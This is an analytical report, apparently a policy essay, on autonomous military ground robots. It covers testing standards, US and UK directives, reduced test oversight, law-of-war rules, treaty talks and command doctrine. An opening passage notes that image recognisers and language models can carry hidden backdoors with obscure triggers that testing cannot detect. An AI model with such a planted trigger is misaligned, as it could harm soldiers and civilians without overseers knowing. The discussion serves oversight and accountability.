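If the trigger is obscure, such as a certain pattern painted on a vehicle, $t$ is practically zero, and testers have almost no chance of discovering the backdoor in 2,995 trials or even a million. Image recognisers, like language models, can carry backdoors. An army that buys labelled pictures from several suppliers therefore has good reason to record where each one came from.

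### What official guidance requires

Directive 3000.09 has a one-page section on verification and testing. It covers armed robots with a remote operator as well as autonomous ones, but not unarmed vehicles, so most supply robots of the kind used in Ukraine would fall outside it. Testing must be realistic, account for enemies who adapt, and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to Hamilton's worry about behaviour that no designer intended. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and operators' mistakes as possible causes of failure, so a developer can't simply blame a wrong shot on the enemy or the operator.

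The section requires developers to test any change made after initial operational testing, using automated tools and simulation where feasible, to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating states" and may have to test each one. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, they may need to test the whole system again.

The more specific instructions for testing changes suit software with distinct modes, such as "searching", "tracking" and "firing". Retraining a recogniser may change what the gun shoots at without changing any of these modes. The general duty to test changes covers that case, but the specific instructions give testers little help with it. Testers must also confirm that developers can reprogram the system quickly. This is useful when a fault appears in the field, though each change requires more testing.

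The directive's standard is "sufficient confidence", but it does not specify a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. It assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) takes a similar approach. It requires confidence in an AI system to be in proportion to how much its users rely on it. It sets no fixed scale of dependability, and the people who own the risk have to judge the evidence throughout the system's life. The lack of a fixed scale makes sense for rules that cover both personnel software and weapons, but two officials could reach different conclusions from the same trials.

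Under British rules, when the UK Ministry of Defence buys a civilian robot that uses AI, it must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those of military use. It must then test how far performance drops, especially under deliberate interference by an enemy. A walking robot with a good record in warehouses would need new trials in mud and smoke and under jamming. When an AI system cannot meet some of the requirements, the ministry allows officials to adapt those requirements, provided they assess and manage the added risk.

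The American rules may soon change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing. There was no public sign of a replacement by early December. Meanwhile, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make testing criteria law and require the Pentagon to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

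### Who is left to do the testing

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. Directive 3000.09 makes the office responsible for realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and for assessing whether the weapons under its oversight meet them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. It went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 it was back up to 45.

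The part of the office that covers land warfare fell from 19 posts to four and then rose to five, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had ended or merged, so not every removal meant less scrutiny. But staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults had grown. One of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare, which any tester of ground robots needs to know.

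Hegseth justified the cuts by arguing that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Speed matters when an enemy changes tactics every few weeks, but the office oversees only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Although Directive 3000.09 requires testing however the Pentagon buys a weapon, the office will not check that testing on most fast-track projects.

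Outsiders can also check less. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, August 2026) reported that the office had removed its annual reports from public view. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since an enemy doesn't have to search for a fault that has been published. But researchers can no longer compare a manufacturer's claims with the office's findings.

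In a separate audit, GAO questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The office that should advise them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan for responsible AI, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports.

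The Pentagon intends to rely more on experience in the field. In October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, its effort to adopt autonomous weapons faster, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems it expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Only combat tests systems under real conditions against a real enemy. But soldiers and civilians would be harmed by the first failures, and units can calculate a failure rate only if they record the missions that went wrong, which Ukraine's official count leaves out.

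## The law of war, weapons policy and treaty talks

An army that tests robots in combat must obey the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. This law already applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but countries disagree about whether these weapons also need their own rules.

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the relevant rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic rules on attacks as binding custom. These rules bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. A robot has no legal duties, so any duty to recognise surrender falls on whoever sends it.

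Unlike a rifleman, who decides about one target at one moment, a commander who switches on an autonomous sentry for the night makes a single decision that may lead to many attacks, without knowing whom the gun will hit or when. The commander must therefore make some legal judgements hours in advance and rely on the machine to apply them.

### Four rules for an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objects, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. Somebody therefore has to choose a confidence threshold for the recogniser. Even if its scores were perfectly accurate, a threshold of 60 per cent would let a robot fire at people with a 40 per cent chance of being civilians. The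 scores may also be far from accurate, as the Air Force's overconfident targeting program showed.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help to estimate the harm, for example by calculating how far fragments will fly, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a machine-gun post that covers a bridge may save many lives before a brigade crosses, but achieve little an hour later. If the robot has lost its radio link, the commander can't update it when the brigade has crossed. The commander could deal with this by making the robot's permission to attack expire at a set time, or by using the robot only where no civilians are likely to be.

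Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own forces. A robot can wait or drive closer without risking a soldier's life, so the law may require a commander who uses one to check more. If a remotely operated robot is available and would do the same job with less risk to civilians, the commander should normally choose it over an autonomous one. Calling off an attack is harder when the communications link is down, because the robot must then detect the problem by itself.

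The fourth rule protects people who are out of the fight. Nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to resist, unless that person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A wounded man still holding a rifle may be a lawful target or protected, depending on whether he can use it. Commanders also may not order that there be no survivors. Sending unsupervised robots to attack a trench could have much the same effect if they can't recognise surrender.

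### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish the result. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

A legal reviewer can assess a rifle mostly by its ammunition and intended use, because a rifle works the same way in a desert and a town, and the soldier decides whom to shoot. An autonomous robot's software makes part of that decision, and its error rate may be acceptable in an empty desert but not in a town. The reviewer therefore needs test results for each kind of place and may have to approve the robot only for some of them.

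Learning makes this harder because the review covers only the version of the software that was examined. A 2006 Red Cross guide to weapons reviews says that states should also review weapons they modify later. If every new version counts as a modification, a robot that engineers retrain daily would need a review every day, but without any further reviews it could eventually choose targets in a way that no lawyer has examined.

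A sensible compromise would depend on what the update could affect. Retraining a driving policy to cope with mud probably raises no new question about whom the robot may attack. Teaching the recogniser to report "person digging" does, because both soldiers and farmers dig. Robots that keep learning in the field, as Hamilton proposed, are the hardest case, because their behaviour can change without anyone releasing a new version. An army could let such a robot keep learning to drive but freeze the parts that select targets.

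The Department of Defense requires legal reviews of weapon modifications as well as new purchases. Its Directive 3000.09 also requires a new senior-level review if an approved autonomous weapon falls outside its earlier approval because of changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the enemy's expected countermeasures. This test is reasonable for a planned upgrade but less useful for many small updates that are each too minor to trigger a review and together produce a very different weapon.

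### When a commander commits a crime

A person can break the law of war without committing a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Intent can include knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sends a robot that shoots at everyone into an inhabited village would probably meet that standard, even without wanting any particular villager to die. If the commander had relied in good faith on thorough tests, the standard would not be met, even if the robot killed civilians.

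Many real cases would fall in between, with a commander who knew the robot was unreliable and used it anyway. The court's statute generally requires more than such recklessness. But in a 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The same decision to use a robot might therefore lead to a conviction in one court and an acquittal in another.

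The separate doctrine of command responsibility makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot cannot form criminal intent. A commander can be liable under it when a lieutenant deliberately sets a robot on civilians, but probably not when a robot malfunctions, even if the commander ignored bad test results and so would seem to meet the "should have known" standard. Some lawyers want to extend the doctrine to machines, though no international court appears to have done so.

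The first wrongful shooting by a robot may be an accident that nobody could have foreseen. But if the commander reads the report and sends the same robot out again unchanged, a prosecutor will find it much easier to prove after a second wrongful shooting that the commander knew of the risk. Armies therefore have a good reason to record what their robots fired at and why, although careless commanders have a reason to avoid creating such evidence.

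The 2026 strike on a school in Iran shows how blame can be spread among many people. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, put the death toll at 175. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames both the people who failed to record that the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 and those who built a system that acted on the old information so quickly. Somebody must also have approved the strike. Each may have been careless, but carelessness alone does not usually amount to the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The state would still be responsible for a violation by its forces and could owe compensation, but that does not settle whether a moral responsibility gap remains.

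### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons in force since January 2023, neither bans them nor requires a human to approve every attack, though it is often described as doing one or the other. The Pentagon has encouraged the confusion by claiming, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, to maintain in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It does not define "appropriate", and a commander could exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

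The approval process depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select targets itself is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. An operator who tells a robot to attack a particular formation of tanks has selected a specific group, but one who tells it to attack any tank of a certain model has not.

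An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. At both stages the officials check, among other things, for a legal review and for adequate human judgement.

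Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment;
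- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Bullfrog gun mount, which asks an operator for permission to fire, is in the first group as long as it has no autonomous mode. If its maker added a supervised mode for shooting down drones that attack a crewed vehicle, the gun could still be exempt under the second group. A mode that selected soldiers as targets would need senior approval, because soldiers aren't equipment. The same gun could therefore go through very different procedures depending on a software setting and how it is meant to be used.

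The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so these would still apply. Exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so an army unit can try out an autonomous weapon before the second approval.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The annual defence bill released in December 2024 would require yearly reports to Congress on approvals and deployments, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Emerging Technology Observatory lists another provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. Both provisions would help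 lawmakers but not necessarily the public, since the notices may include a classified annex.

Other Pentagon guidance on AI carries less weight. KJZZ reports that the six tenets of responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, not a formal instruction, and that four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.

### An update with no public text

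President Trump ordered the directive's rewrite on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review of the directive every year. No new text or announcement was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed, and the 2023 version remains the only one available to the public.

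The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. Systems must comply with applicable laws, but the memorandum doesn't mention the law of war by name or repeat the phrase about human judgement. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, which is relevant to surveillance, but it says little about cases where a robot shoots the wrong person.

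The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine is a separate sign of such a change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* says the doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for revising the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes classifying the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Suppose a program at headquarters assigns a target to each of twenty armed robots, and an operator accepts the whole list with one click. Each robot might count as semi-autonomous because the program assigned its target, while the program might go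 unreviewed because it isn't a weapon. The CSIS proposal would close that gap, but it could also subject a lot of ordinary planning software to review.

### Companies that limit military use

NSPM-11 also takes a side in a dispute between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using them for any lawful purpose. The military already relied on Claude. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that it used the models in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and on the first day of the war with Iran.

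The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

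The government has a strong case against remote shutdowns, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle. It also argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how to use force. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. A company that refuses to let a language model choose targets could be objecting on moral grounds, or it could be warning of a technical limit, like a manufacturer who says a vehicle can't cross deep water. A contract that forbids one use in advance is much less dangerous to troops than a switch that can shut down a system mid-mission.

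The clause on modifications could help the lawyers who review weapons. If a supplier changes a model without telling anyone, the robot is no longer the one the army tested. But the clause might delay an urgent repair if the company finds a dangerous fault and has to wait for permission to fix it.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could write some of these rules into law, so that a defence secretary couldn't change them alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the framework would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

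These requirements may be weaker than they sound. A related U.S. Senate bill, S. 4682, calls for supervision and a means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. Both would matter most when a robot fights without a radio link, but a designer could argue that neither is appropriate for a robot meant to fight that way.

The committee took most of its text from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, with some important differences.

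| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three senior officials at each stage | One under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| What officials can waive | The senior review, for urgent military need | The updated legal review before fielding, for a real conflict or compelling national interest |

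The earlier first review and the time limit would make the process stricter. But the bill would give most of the authority to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also promotes new technology. It would also let that official postpone an updated legal review during a war, when new versions are likely to arrive fastest. At the Army's usual pace of updates, a three-year approval could span six versions of its driving software, and the bill would treat a "substantially similar variant" as approved too.

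Under another clause, the secretary could exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if a review showed it to be safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. Researchers have not yet carried out such a comparison. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object to an exemption. The bill also forbids autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sets two levels according to how dangerous a failure would be, but doesn't say what a human has to do at either level.

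O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the committee's provisions would effectively override the update ordered by NSPM-11. The provisions would limit what an update could remove, but they wouldn't require a human in the loop for each attack, because the 2023 directive never did.

None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate's version did not get enough votes to proceed to debate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes a House amendment that would extend Pentagon policy to AI systems that recommend or help plan attacks. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majority starts again, probably with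 Reed as chair of the Senate committee.

### The conference in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference on 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted the conference to order negotiations on a new protocol, to be finished within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

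The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November and produced less than that. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

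Most countries at the conference wanted binding rules. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. The United States and Russia opposed a binding instrument. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua cites the Guardian's account that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks. LB.ua also lists Ukraine, which has the most experience of ground robots in combat, among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol.

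Supporters of binding rules fear that armies will come to depend on autonomous weapons before any limits exist. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. Opponents worry about giving up an advantage. Some American defence leaders have said the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

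### A new ban or the existing law

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people directly, and that restricts the rest. In 2021 it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate, and on its use where civilians are present. It also proposed requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

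The United States has argued that existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. In a 2018 paper for the convention's experts, it added that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. On this view, banning a whole class of weapons could lead to more civilian deaths if the machines turn out to be better than soldiers.

The two positions agree about many machines and differ most sharply over those that select people as targets.

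| Machine | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that an operator aims and fires remotely | No senior review | Not covered |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a crewed vehicle | No senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Robot that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Senior review | Allowed within limits, if predictable |
| Sentry that selects and shoots people by itself | Senior review, which may approve it | Banned |

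There are practical as well as moral reasons to treat people differently from equipment. A tank is nearly always a military object and is recognisable by its shape. A person can be a lawful target at one moment and protected the next, after dropping a rifle or being wounded. No published test has shown that a machine can reliably tell the difference, so the evidence so far supports the Red Cross's position on what armies should field now. That evidence doesn't show that machines will never be able to, so a permanent ban needs either a prediction that they won't or a moral argument that doesn't depend on error rates.

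The American position has a different weakness. Existing law can be enough only if somebody applies it carefully to each weapon, but the Pentagon doesn't disclose its reviews and has cut the office that checks its tests. A treaty could require states to share at least some of this information. Without that information, other countries have to rely on each army's assurance that its robots are lawful.

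A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. In 1997 a group of countries impatient with the same convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States and Russia never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put the same pressure on its neighbours to leave, especially if jamming made their remotely operated robots useless.

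## Command doctrine: units, orders and refusal

The law of war puts duties on commanders, so an army has to decide who commands a robot at any given moment. Its doctrine also has to specify what the robot may do when it loses contact, and how its software can tell a real order from a fake one. Armies have announced many new robotics headquarters and jobs but have published much less about these questions.

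### Turning a commander's intent into limits

The US Army gives subordinates a lot of freedom under an approach called mission command. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) lists mutual trust, shared understanding and "disciplined initiative" among the elements of this approach. Commanders explain both a task and its purpose. Subordinates use this purpose, called the commander's intent, to guide them when events depart from the plan. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to block a road until civilians have left a nearby village. If the evacuation runs late, the lieutenant will stay longer, and will let an ambulance through even though the orders didn't mention ambulances.

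No army could yet rely on a robot for that. A person has to translate the intent into conditions that software can check before each shot:

$$\text{fire}\ \Rightarrow\ x\in Z,\quad t_0\le t\le t_1,\quad c\in C$$

Here $x$ is the target's position and $Z$ is the permitted area. The time $t$ must fall between $t_0$ and $t_1$, and the recogniser's label for the target, $c$, must be on the permitted list $C$. For the roadblock, $Z$ might be 400 metres of road, the permitted hours might be 2 to 5 a.m., and the list might include only armoured vehicles.

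The translation leaves out the purpose. If the last civilians leave at three, the robot goes on blocking the road for two more hours, and if they leave at six, it stops an hour too early. While the radio link works, the commander could solve this by giving short permissions and renewing them. With a 30-minute permission, a robot that loses contact stops shooting within half an hour, but an enemy could then open the road by jamming the link for that long.

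A language model that plans missions might interpret the commander's intent well enough to adjust. A cautious doctrine would let it tighten the limits but never loosen them, so it could hold fire because of an ambulance but couldn't add trucks to the target list.

Governments disagree about whether setting limits in advance gives people enough control over autonomous weapons. The British defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select targets, and accepts that this may mean setting a weapon's limits beforehand. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China said autonomous weapons were acceptable only if, among other conditions, people could suspend them at any time. Read literally, the Chinese condition would rule out a robot that has lost contact with its operators, while the British policy could allow it. But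 the Chinese paper is a negotiating position and may not match how China's army plans to fight. Ukraine made its unmanned forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, but there is much more documentation of how it uses them than of its doctrine.

### Deciding whether to retreat

Robots will often be out of contact with their commanders when they have to make a hard decision. An American officer quoted in Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* wants "machines, not soldiers" to make first contact with the enemy, which would put the robots where jamming is likely to be worst. The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026) reports that the Army's operational guidance of October 2026, *How the Army Fights*, acknowledges that the Army relies too heavily on vulnerable space links for communications. The guidance calls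 for hardened ground networks, including fibre-optic cable.

Hamilton's example of robots swimming up a river shows what people would have to decide beforehand. An enemy attacks, headquarters is out of reach, and one of the robots has to choose between going on and retreating. Suppose that 300 robots set out and 200 are left. The robot in command estimates that going on will cost 150 more robots and has a 40 per cent chance of success, while retreating will cost 50. It should go on if

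$$P\,V>L_{\text{on}}-L_{\text{back}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $L_{\text{on}}$ and $L_{\text{back}}$ are the expected losses from going on and from retreating, and $V$ is the value of the mission, measured in robots. Going on costs 100 extra robots here, so it makes sense only if success is worth more than 250.

Software can estimate the losses, but a human has to set $V$, and $V$ may change while the group is out of contact. If another unit has already destroyed the target, $V$ is zero, but the group has no way to get that information.

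The estimates may also be poor. If the robot in command is in touch with only 20 neighbours and 10 of them stop transmitting, it could estimate that the enemy has destroyed half the group, even if the attack has hit only one stretch of the river or just disabled some radios.

If each robot decided for itself whether to go on or turn back, too few might arrive to do the job. A hierarchy avoids this but needs a line of succession, which creates a problem that Hamilton doesn't discuss. Robots that lose contact with their commander can't tell whether it has sunk or is only out of range. If the next in line takes over while the old commander is still working, half the group may advance while the other half retreats.

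Engineers who run one database on many computers face the same problem and often solve it with a quorum. A robot could command the group only while in contact with more than half of its original 300 members, meaning at least 151 robots including itself. Two separated parts can't both contain 151 robots, so there can never be two commanders. But once 150 robots are lost, which would take 50 more losses in the example, no robot can qualify, so a human must also choose a default in advance, such as heading home. Hierarchical learning can train a policy to command subordinates, but the right default depends on what the mission is worth to the people who ordered it.

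A robot that retreats may expose the soldiers it is covering, so a commander might forbid it to leave without permission. Doctrine can also let a robot decide where to move without letting it decide when to fire. Similarly, under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost communications could attack only targets an operator had already selected.

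### Checking that an order is genuine

Hamilton considers it essential that the robots know who is issuing legitimate orders, but doesn't explain how they would. Ordinary cryptography can do much of the work. The commander's device signs each order with a secret key, and every robot carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The robot's software should accept an order $m$ only if it passes four checks:

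$$\text{accept } m\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Verify}_k(m,s)=1,\quad n>n_{\text{last}},\quad t\le t_{\text{end}},\quad m\in A_k$$

The signature $s$ must match the order and the sender's key $k$. The order's serial number $n$ must be higher than the last one received, so an enemy can't record yesterday's order to advance and replay it today. The order must not have passed its expiry time, $t_{\text{end}}$, and must belong to $A_k$, the set of orders that the key's holder may give. A supply sergeant, for example, might be allowed to redirect a robot but not to release its weapons.

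The scheme is weaker when robots command other robots. An enemy who captures an ordinary robot gets only public keys, but a robot commander carries a secret key that the enemy may be able to extract and use. Headquarters can cancel the key, but robots out of contact won't receive the cancellation. If keys expire after six hours, the enemy can misuse a stolen one for six hours at most, but a genuine robot commander also loses its authority after six hours of jamming.

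A valid signature also can't show that the people at the top have a right to command. In April 1961 a group of retired French generals seized power in Algiers, and some serving officers joined them. President de Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey the rebels. Conscripts heard the broadcast on transistor radios, many stopped cooperating, and the revolt collapsed within days. Robots that only checked signatures would have accepted orders from the serving officers who had joined the revolt until somebody cancelled those officers' keys.

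### What the Pentagon has decided

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what American forces fire at. The document is unclassified, but the newest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the changes, and NDTV carried its account. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. According to the chapter, faster wars and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

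This is a forecast rather than permission to use such systems now. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply any. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Bloomberg's account mentions no rule for a robot that has lost contact with its commander.

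More automation could also make targeting safer. Several experts hope software will check proposed targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might catch a school that a military database still lists as part of a compound.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star general or admiral. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as a headquarters organised around a mission rather than a region, like US Cyber Command, with its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up a component command. The new command would integrate forces "in support of" the regional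 commanders who run American wars. Under that arrangement, a robot unit in the Pacific would presumably fight under the Pacific commander.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

- by 4 December 2026, instruct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December 2026, confer with Congress about the command's powers;
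- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

There was no public sign by 5 December that the instruction on careers had gone out.

Congress could slow the plan. The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The Senate committee's defence bill provides for a similar command with more limited buying powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether the final bill will support the command. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the November memo.

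The Army has turned its Futures and Concepts Command into a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. It plans for III Corps to test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and for V Corps to test an autonomous company that breaches obstacles, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026).

However, most robots would go to ordinary units. The Army closed a 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe less than a year after launching it. A general said the Army wanted all its units to learn, whereas Ukraine and Russia had created separate brigades and forces for unmanned systems, according to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026). Spreading robots across units gives more commanders experience with them but may also scatter the specialists. Lawmakers from both parties asked how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine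 without the battalion.

Some of those specialists will be robotics technicians, a new job for warrant officers, who are technical experts ranking between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. The first ten started in October 2026. Candidates take a 19-week course in which they build drones that navigate without satellite positioning or radio, as Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) reports. They then advise commanders at brigade level.

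Responsibility stays with the commander, who may know much less about the robots than the technician. Colonel Kevin Bradley, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants future leaders to study programming, robot repair and networks. That would help them ask better questions, but even a commander who can program still has to learn how a particular robot behaves in conditions such as smoke.

### Soldiers who refuse

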